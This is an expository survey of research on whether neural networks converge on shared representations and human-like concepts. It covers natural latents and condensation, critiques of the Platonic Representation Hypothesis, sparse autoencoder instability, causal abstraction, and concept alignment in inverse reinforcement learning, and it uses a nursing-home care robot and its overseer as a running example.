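*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates the theory with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of roughly the same shape, arranged in two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones can predict well, but it scores badly on a question about the last few points, because answering it requires nearly everything that came before. A model with separate latents for the common shape, the position of each group and the position of each cluster scores much better. A person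 looking at the points would mention the same features.

Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same data must correspond. An agent using one condensation can calculate any latent in the other from its own latents that contribute to at least the same observables. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. Condensation therefore extends the guarantee from one concept to a structure of concepts, but the match is looser because information can sit in a more general latent in one model than in the other.

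Perfect condensation is as fragile as an exact natural latent, because any one observable must be enough to reveal every latent that contributes to it. The two bits that agree 90 per cent of the time fail this condition too. If the general notebook holds the face and the voice's notebook records only whether the voice differs from the face, answering a question about the voice alone requires reading 1.469 bits, although the answer contains only 1 bit. The excess is the same 0.469 bits as before. Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect condensations by allowing for information that has leaked into neighbouring latents.

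The theory has few realistic examples. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) works through an example in which the latents are the biases of many dice and each observation is the sum of a few rolls, but he would like less artificial ones. He doubts that his strongest conditions suit ordinary visual scenes. For example, a tree and one of its branches are so close in size that the observations that reveal the tree's general shape may also have to include the branch.

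His example of a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down at random at each step, suggests what a realistic match might look like. Two models can divide the walk into stretches at different points. Their latents then don't correspond one to one, but a few latents in one model determine each latent in the other. The same would be true of a nurse who divides the night by shifts and a robot that divides it by battery charges. Such a match could be good enough for an overseer. "Harm" wouldn't need a single counterpart in the robot's world model, as long as a few quantities in that model together determined whether the patient was harmed.

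Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticised Wentworth's programme because its early theorems described infinite systems, because those theorems did not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions, and because two years of theory had produced no major experiments. The 2025 theorem resolves the first criticism, since it covers finite systems and quantifies the errors. The second still stands, because the theorem applies however Bob stores his latents and so doesn't explain how a mind encodes them. As for the third, the claim that many different minds arrive at the same concepts is mainly empirical, and trained neural networks offer the most direct way to test it.

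## Whether neural networks converge on the same representations

Researchers have to decide how to compare two neural networks before they can find out whether the networks have learned the same concepts. One network might encode a photograph as 768 numbers and another as 3,200, and the seventh number in one has no particular connection to the seventh in the other. Philosophers were already arguing about this problem in the 1990s, when neural networks were much smaller.

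### An argument about Nebraska

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed comparing minds by the geometry of their states. He pictured each perception or thought as a point in a space with many dimensions, and each concept as a region of that space. In a space for faces, for example, similar faces are close together. On this view, two people can understand each other without having exactly the same concepts, as long as their concepts have similar positions.

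Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that positions are comparable only in spaces with the same dimensions. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person places Nebraska on a dimension that the second lacks, and we can't determine from geometry alone how much this matters. They also argued that things are always similar in some particular respect, and that which respect it is can matter a great deal, since a landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very much like one without a tiger but be far more dangerous.

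Churchland answered with work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* summarises. Laakso and Cottrell gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distance between each pair of inputs inside each network, and checked whether the pairs that were far apart in one were also far apart in the other. A distance is a single number however many dimensions a space has, so the method can ignore the dimensions and compare networks of any size. They found that networks with different structures developed strongly similar patterns when they learned the same task. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they match the units of a computer model to recordings from a brain, and *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposes a similar solution.

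Fodor and Lepore thought this solved the wrong problem. The dimensions of a network's space are its neurons, but the dimensions that matter for meaning are properties such as redness or distance from Guadalajara. Someone who finds matching patterns of activity still needs an argument that the patterns mean the same thing. That seems right, and it also applies to the recent studies of much larger networks.

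### Two measures and five photographs

Recent studies mostly use two measures, which can give very different answers. Suppose an image model processes five photographs, of a nurse, a doctor, a bed, a chair and an apple, and two language models process their captions. Real models place each item in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Here each model has only one, so every item has a position on a line:

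| | Nurse | Doctor | Bed | Chair | Apple | Neighbour overlap with image model | CKA with image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | −4 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | – | – |
| Language model 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 | −3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Language model 2 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are close to each other. For each item i, we find its k nearest items in model A, called N_A(i), and in model B, called N_B(i). With m items in total,

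overlap = (1/m) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

With k = 1, the nurse and the doctor are each other's nearest neighbours in the image model, and so are the bed and the chair. The apple's nearest neighbour is the chair. Language model 1 gives the same neighbours, except that the apple's is the doctor. Four of the five match, so the overlap is 0.8.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole layout. After shifting each model's items so that their average position is zero, we compute the similarity K(i, j) of every pair of items by multiplying their coordinates together and adding up the results. Then

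CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j)² × Σᵢⱼ K_B(i, j)²).

CKA is 1 when the two tables of similarities are proportional, and close to 0 when they have little in common. When the items lie on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions. For language model 1, that is 11² / (62 × 46), or 0.04. This model groups the items almost as the image model does but arranges the groups differently. Language model 2 has nearly the same overall layout as the image model, but it places the doctor next to the bed, so two items have new nearest neighbours.

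Unrelated models don't score zero on either measure. If someone shuffled the captions at random, both scores would average 0.25 in this example.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data, goals and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the same way, a photograph and its caption each give a partial view of one event, and a model that learns enough about either should end up representing the event.

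Part of the evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from comparing 78 image models on photographs of places. For each photograph, the comparison looked at its nearest neighbours, meaning the other photographs that a model represented most similarly. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weaker models did. The paper also compared image models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using the ten nearest neighbours of each picture and each caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models.

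Huh and colleagues attribute this convergence partly to the number of tasks modern models handle. Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so general models have less room to differ. Larger models can also represent more solutions, so the best one is more likely to be among them.

The overlap was small, although the trend is striking. For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, it was 0.135 on 1,024 pictures, meaning that the models shared an average of 1.35 of each picture's ten nearest neighbours. That is about 14 times what chance would produce, but still far from a shared representation.

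Stitching experiments, which Huh and colleagues review, are more direct evidence about translation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, then test whether the combination works. In one study, a single linear map was enough for a language model to caption pictures and answer questions about them using an image model's representations. So the language model could use what the image model had encoded, whatever the overlap between their neighbours. But the researchers had to learn the map from examples, and its success on captions doesn't show that it would carry over subtler information.

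*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but rejects the further claim that they are converging on reality. It points out that the theory of Huh and colleagues assumes each sensor gives a one-to-one record of the underlying events. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors capture different information, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Training can't remove such differences, just as it can't make a patient's face and voice always show the same degree of distress.

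### Agreement by chance

Larger networks can look more alike just because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. One is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. CKA rises by chance when there are many dimensions and few test items. Two networks producing only independent noise would score about 0.16 with one dimension for every five test items, and about 0.89 with eight dimensions for every item. The real models in the study covered almost exactly this range of dimensions per item, though the effect is smaller for them because they don't use all their dimensions equally.

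The other reason is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If the networks have 24 and 32 layers, researchers have 768 chances to find a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeating the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s becomes

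(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

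### What happens with millions of pictures

Two models may pick the same neighbour from a set of only 1,024 pictures because the set contains nothing better. If only one other photograph shows a car, both an image model and a language model will probably pick it. With a million pictures, the image model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make of car.

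Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether representations still match when more pictures are added. For DINOv2, an image model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap for pairs of image models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

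Part of this fall occurs because the test gets harder as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 pictures, but fewer than one in a million of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues always compared the closest 1 per cent, the overlap barely changed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also found that the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as they increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384, using a different collection of captioned photographs. The overlap hardly fell for copies of one language model that differed only in their random starting points. So a larger test set doesn't have to reduce the overlap, and the drop between images and text reflects a real difference in how the models organise fine detail.

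Short captions could explain the difference, since "a dog on a beach" leaves out the breed, the weather and the camera angle. Koepke and colleagues therefore had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into classes such as dog breeds. Longer captions increased agreement between image and language models, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between photographs, this agreement reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level among image models. On CKA, which depends more on the broad layout, it reached 83 to 92 per cent.

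Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, many of them newer and stronger. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models didn't continue the upward trend. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than using the newer models' average overlap for every model would have. The trend partly continued on easier tests of common sense and text prediction, but many recent models already score close to the maximum on these.

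### Shared connections and unequal distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole layout and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences. To describe the whole layout without relying on exact distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, directly or through other items.

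In the toy example, the image model's tree links nurse to doctor, doctor to bed, bed to chair, and chair to apple. Language model 1's tree links bed to chair, chair to nurse, nurse to doctor, and doctor to apple. Two of the four links are the same, so the tree overlap is 0.5.

You et al. used the same kind of correction for chance on 204 pairs of image and language models. Tree overlap was above chance in every pair and generally rose with the models' ability, much as neighbour overlap did. They concluded that the convergence is global as well as local when measured by which items are connected rather than by the distances between them.

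Shi and colleagues found a weakness in this argument. Tree overlap partly measures neighbour overlap again, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the toy example, both shared links, nurse to doctor and bed to chair, join nearest neighbours. Across 136 pairs of real models, such links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match improved with model size. There is therefore good evidence that models share some structure beyond close neighbours, but not that they converge.

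You and colleagues then gave less credit for shared neighbours whose distances differed between the models. If the distances are d_A and d_B, each rescaled to make the two models comparable, the credit is

exp(−|ln(d_A / d_B)| / τ).

τ sets the tolerance, and a smaller τ is stricter. The average score fell to 85.6 per cent of its original value at τ = 1, to 39.2 per cent at τ = 0.1, and to 5.8 per cent at τ = 0.01. Tree overlap fell by similar amounts, as did both measures in a second test with video and text.

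The last figure looks worse than it is, because at τ = 0.01 a 1 per cent difference in distance removes nearly two thirds of the credit. All three figures are roughly what we would get if the distances differed by 15 to 20 per cent on average. That would be a minor error for many purposes, but it could still rearrange many items in a space where most distances are nearly equal. The stronger evidence against convergence in distances is that the advantage of more capable models shrank as the test became stricter.

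### Why the studies disagree

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they test for different strengths of agreement. Two models might have the same nearest neighbours for each item, the same ranking of all other items by distance from it, the same order for all distances taken together, or the same distances. Each guarantees the ones before it but not the ones after. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis amounts to a claim that the distances are the same, but its main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest forms of agreement.

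They also question whether the correction for chance has ruled out global convergence. Larger models tend to spread information over more dimensions in some layers, and this raises the best score that shuffled captions can achieve. If that score rises faster than the real one, subtracting it can turn an upward trend into a downward one. The following table gives the correlation between language-model size and CKA in four families of models, using the best-matching layers:

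| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The corrected trend kept the same direction in all four families when Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, using either the middle or the last one. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

That is a fair conclusion, but it isn't positive evidence for convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so chance could easily produce a trend in either. The results also depend on how researchers scale the representations. With another standard method, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layer reversed to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even neighbour overlap, which had held up in the other tests, doesn't always increase with model size.

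Shi and colleagues also tested whether the distances in the image and language models fall in the same order and differ only because the scale is stretched unevenly. Allowing for uneven stretching explained almost none of the difference that remained after a linear adjustment, so the models differ in which things they represent as more alike.

### What an overseer could do with shared neighbourhoods

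Two systems can agree completely about which events are similar and still disagree about which ones are harmful. Suppose the nurse and the care robot both arrange four events in the same order, with the same spacing: a stinging injection, a firm grip, a forced turn and a fall. The nurse counts the forced turn and the fall as harmful, while the robot counts only the fall. Every measure of similarity would give them a perfect score, but the robot would still classify forcing the frightened patient to turn as harmless.

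This disagreement would be easier to fix if the robot grouped events the way the nurse does. If it already places the forced turn near other events she calls harmful, she may need only a few examples to correct it. If it places the forced turn near changing a pillow, because both take about a minute and use the same arm movements, she would need many more.

A low similarity score doesn't rule out translation, either. Shi and colleagues repeatedly trained a simple linear network to compress its input and reconstruct it. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of networks passed their tests on neighbours, distances or CKA, however many examples they had. The output stage of such a network can undo any stretching of its internal representation, so two networks can do the same job with differently stretched representations. A single matrix can then convert one representation into the other.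 An overseer who needs translation should therefore care more about whether a conversion works, as in the stitching experiments, than about whether two representations look alike.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that measured similarity depends on the test data as well as on the models, and that researchers don't agree on what the models would be converging to. The studies above mostly used photographs of things like animals, vehicles and buildings. A high score on these would be little evidence that models represent consent in the same way, because people can seldom recognise consent from a photograph. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that without a rule for deciding what a representation is about, researchers could mistake an accidental correlation for a shared picture of the world. This doubt is close to Fodor and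 Lepore's.

Shared training data may explain part of the agreement. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and decided which photographs to take, upload and caption. Koepke and colleagues write that we should expect broad agreement about categories from overlapping internet data. If so, the agreement supports the natural abstraction hypothesis less strongly, because the models may have picked up categories that people had already put into the data. An overseer might not mind, since she wants the system to learn human categories.

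However, she should be more careful with a system that learned mainly from something else, such as a robot trained on pressure sensors and its own movements. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies a closer case, networks that learn to predict an environment. It reports evidence that their representations converge, but also that the design of the network limits how much. A nursing home therefore could not assume that two robots that predict equally well had learned the same concepts, even if both had trained in the same building.

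## Whether interpretability tools find one list of concepts

Similarity scores describe a whole representation, so a head nurse can't use them to find out whether her robot has a concept of refusal, or where in its network to look for one. She would need a list of what the network represents. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, have tried to make such lists, mostly with a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

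### How a sparse autoencoder works

The individual numbers in a representation make a poor list of concepts because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has numbers, so it gives each property a direction in its space of representations, and most directions involve many numbers. An SAE is a small second network that tries to recover these directions, which researchers call features. It relies on the assumption that any one input contains only a few features.

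Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the two halves of an SAE. An encoder turns a representation x into a list f of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the representation from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ sets most strengths to zero and leaves none of them negative. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is the sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the offset. Training minimises

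‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt representation. S grows with the number or strength of the active features, and λ sets how heavily S counts. A popular variant, TopK, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 768 numbers in each representation, and an SAE for it might have 16,384 features with 64 active at a time. To label a feature, researchers or a language model then read the passages on which it is most active.

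Leask and colleagues call a list of features canonical if it is unique (no other list would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry breaks down into others). A canonical list for the care robot would amount to a learned ontology. It wouldn't satisfy premise 3, since nobody would have fixed it in advance, but overseers could use it much as they would a written one. They could check whether it had an entry for refusal and see when that entry was active. If the list was complete, they could also be confident that they weren't overlooking another concept that affected what the robot did.

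### Different seeds, sizes and amounts of data

Training starts from random numbers, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. If a network has one true list of features, the choice of seed shouldn't change which features an SAE finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

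Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. On a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of features found in more than one. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others.

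Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

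The size of the dictionary also changes the list. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these features reduced the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information it lacked, while others duplicated what was already there. To test whether features were atomic, they trained another SAE on an existing SAE's feature directions. It split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

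The loss function encourages such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and S counts the active features. An SAE with six features represents a blue square as "blue" plus "square", with a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination. It reconstructs the blue square equally well with a penalty of λ, but has no separate feature for "blue". A care robot's SAE could likewise have features for a refused turn, a refused meal and a refused wash, but none for refusal in general.

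These SAEs may have needed more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations (representations that a model produces as it reads text) with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For the model Gemma 2 2B, the table gives the percentage of features shared with the reference, by Paulo and Belrose's standard.

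| Activations | BatchTopK, a variant of TopK | ReLU, an older design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

So more data helps. But the SAEs trained on 5 million activations already reconstructed representations nearly as well as the reference, so low reconstruction error is very weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two SAEs will converge on the same features if the loss has a single best solution and training finds it. More data can't guarantee either condition.

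### What stays the same between runs

Other evidence suggests that the lists differ less than these percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, appearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, appearing in at most 5 per cent. Agreement between runs was much higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

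The unstable features also mattered less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them damaged the rebuilt representations much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. Training on more activations, up to 10 billion, reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

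An unstable feature rarely reappears in another run, but the unstable features of one run together span nearly the same region of the space as those of another. Similarly, two surveyors could locate every point in a town using different directions, one measuring north and east from the church and the other measuring north-east and north-west.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data made from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, while 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different pairs of directions can rebuild the same point in a plane, so little in the training favored the original 20.

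This is a plausible explanation of why real features are unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature. The shared region is also large, with an effective dimension about 60 per cent of the whole space's, so knowing that a feature lies in it narrows down the feature's meaning very little.

### One list for several language models

Studies of different language models have found a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from two models if they were active on the same words. They then tested whether the features were arranged alike, so that two features close together in one model had partners close together in the other. The arrangements matched much better than with random pairings. But they kept only pairs whose strongest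 examples shared a word, and dropped pairs that responded mainly to spaces and punctuation, so the result is about features that already seemed to correspond. Several of the models were also closely related, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

Researchers can also train a single list for several models from the start. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one for four language models of about a billion parameters each, made by four organisations. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each numbered feature must stand for the same thing in all four. The shared list retained 96.6 per cent of the variance that separate SAEs explained, and labels written for a feature in one model also worked in the others. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a shared SAE that worked at least as well on a fifth model as on the four that supplied its training data.

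This is encouraging for an overseer of robots from several manufacturers, since she could learn one set of labels. It is weaker evidence that the models arrived at one list by themselves, because Ognev and colleagues' training rewards an SAE for rebuilding one model's representation from another's features, which pushes the features to match. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) warns of a similar bias towards shared features in crosscoders, a related tool for comparing models. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

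### Finding an algorithm in any network

SAEs start from the network and produce a list. Researchers can also start with a human idea of how a task works and look for it in the network. The theory behind this is called causal abstraction. Under this theory, a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if changing a quantity inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm.

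Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal step, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times or in reverse. The test for this step works as follows:

1. Run the network on two sentences, and use a map φ to convert each representation into new coordinates, some of which are meant to hold the order of the names.
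2. Copy those coordinates from the second sentence into the first.
3. Convert the result back with the inverse of φ and let the network finish.
4. Check whether its answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The researchers don't know φ beforehand, so they train it to make the answers agree. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible map, a suitable one exists for practically any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different representations, and that every answer is reachable from some representation. Since each representation identifies its input, φ can work like a lookup table, sending every swapped combination to a representation that produces the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, so the answers can agree even if the network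 doesn't contain the algorithm.

This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues used a non-linear map, which got a perfect score on language models with random parameters that had learned nothing. Linear maps, which can only rotate the space, got near-perfect scores only after the model had finished training. The non-linear maps also failed on names that weren't in their training data.

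The same thing could happen with the robot. Suppose an engineer trains a large network to convert the robot's representations into the nurse's verdicts about harm. The conversion could be useful if it keeps working on new cases, but it wouldn't show that the robot has a concept of harm, because the large network may have learned the concept itself. A conversion is evidence about the robot only if the engineer limits in advance which kinds of conversion are allowed, tests them on new cases, and shows that they fail on an untrained network.

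Restricting the maps to linear ones may miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues think there is good evidence that such encodings exist. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that they play a causal role in some small networks but reports no known example in a large pretrained language model.

### How a linear map can mislead

Even linear maps can seem to reveal structure that a model doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one to support the claim that a language model chooses between "is" and "are" by the subject's gender, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". The map passed the test, although no competent model of English follows this rule.

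Two numbers are enough to show how. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and suppose the network never uses g to choose a verb. Let n control the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". Both sentences have a singular subject, so n = −1 in each. Now choose the new coordinates

u = g and v = n − g.

The man's sentence has u = −1 and v = 0, and the woman's has u = 1 and v = −2. Copying u from the woman's sentence into the man's gives u = 1 and v = 0. Converting back gives n = v + u = 1, so the network outputs "are". Changing the gender seems to have changed the verb, but only because the map makes n depend on both u and v.

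The same error can occur when the result is plausible, unlike this one. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and researchers had suggested that it has an internal quantity for carrying the one. A linear map appeared to find this quantity. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This suggests that the network doesn't depend much on those dimensions, though networks sometimes compensate for a deletion. An overseer should therefore ask for a deletion test as well as a swap before believing that a robot uses a concept.

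### Why the lists differ

An SAE's list could change from run to run because the network has no fixed concepts, because SAEs fail to find the ones it has, or because several ways of dividing up the same content are equally good.

If a trained network had no fixed concepts, its SAEs should look like those of an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters, a much smaller proportion of features were stable. Automatic labels still scored well on the random copy, so a convincing label isn't evidence of a real concept. The drop in stable features shows that the trained GPT-2 has structure the random copy lacks, but a network could have stable concepts and still lack a particular one. To test for a concept of refusal, engineers could fit a linear map on refused turns and try it on refused meals. If the map failed on meals, the robot would either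 lack a single concept of refusal or encode it in a way that a linear map can't capture.

Testing a tool on data with a known answer can expose its faults. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared several designs on artificial data they made from 4,096 known features and on Pythia 160M. In the table, "directions" is the average similarity of paired features from two runs, and "active" is the overlap between the sets of features that the two runs use for the same input.

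| Design | Artificial: directions | Artificial: active | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Strengths can be negative | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Negative strengths, less overlap between features, better encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The standard design failed on artificial data that had a right answer, so its instability elsewhere isn't good evidence that networks lack concepts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because the artificial data included negative strengths, which it can't represent with a single feature. Allowing negative strengths also made the runs on Pythia, the real model, agree more, which suggests that the tool caused some of the disagreement there. But the design that was almost perfectly stable on artificial data was no better than the standard one on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues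 attribute this to the training process. Pythia's representations may also have no unique list to find, and this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The case for several equally good lists is strongest for concepts that vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents colours, temperatures and days of the week along curved shapes. An SAE can represent such a shape with a few features that span all of it or with many that each respond to a small stretch. In practice SAEs mix the two. If a robot represented distress this way, one SAE run might produce features for mild and severe distress, and another features for unease, fear and panic. Neither list would be wrong, just as two languages can divide the colours differently without either being wrong.

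Researchers sometimes accept this explanation too quickly. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations. Features from different runs had an average similarity of only about 0.35, and the paper calls the resulting lists equally valid. Similar reconstruction error isn't enough to show that, because Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs did well while sharing hardly any features with the reference. The evidence would be stronger if a linear conversion between two lists kept working on new inputs, and if changing the corresponding groups of features had the same effect on the network's behaviour. If one list predicted those effects better than the other, the two wouldn't be equally good.

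Until researchers settle this, an overseer could have several SAEs trained on the robot, use each to check whether a patient was refusing, and trust the result more when they agreed. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs. These had far fewer unstable features and rebuilt representations about as well as the original SAEs. But Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found that rarely active features were the least likely to recur. A patient who can refuse only by closing her eyes may be the only one in the home who does so, and a list built from recurring features could easily leave out her refusal.

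## Whether AI concepts match human ones, and whether that helps with values

A complete and stable list of a robot's concepts would help a nursing home little if none of the concepts resembled the nurse's. Researchers have compared AI systems' concepts with people's, and a few have tested whether a closer match helps a system learn what people value.

### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can align their values. People often disagree about values, but they can argue about them because they mostly understand the world in the same terms. Without shared concepts, even a shared value may not help. A young child who watches an adult pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one believes that there is now more juice. The child and the adult could both want equal shares and still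 disagree about which shares are equal. Rane and colleagues also mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background. A system like that might protect snow if someone told it to protect wolves.

In their 2023 paper, Rane and colleagues turned this argument into a mathematical model of a learner that works out what people want by watching them. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the rewards R that best explain a person's observed path ζ. It assumes that the person plans with a correct picture T of what each action does:

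P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) P(R).

Rane and colleagues allow for a person who plans with a simplified picture T̃, which they call a construal. Their learner infers the rewards and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A standard learner infers that she likes the restaurant better.

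Suppose the learner observes Alice in three towns, and only one has a bakery she can reach by the street. She visits the bakery once and the restaurant twice, so the standard learner counts two choices for the restaurant and one for the bakery. The joint learner infers that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the unlocked buildings, because nothing else explains all three trips. If she knew about the buildings, she would go to the same kind of place every time. If she didn't know about them and preferred the restaurant, she would never visit a bakery.

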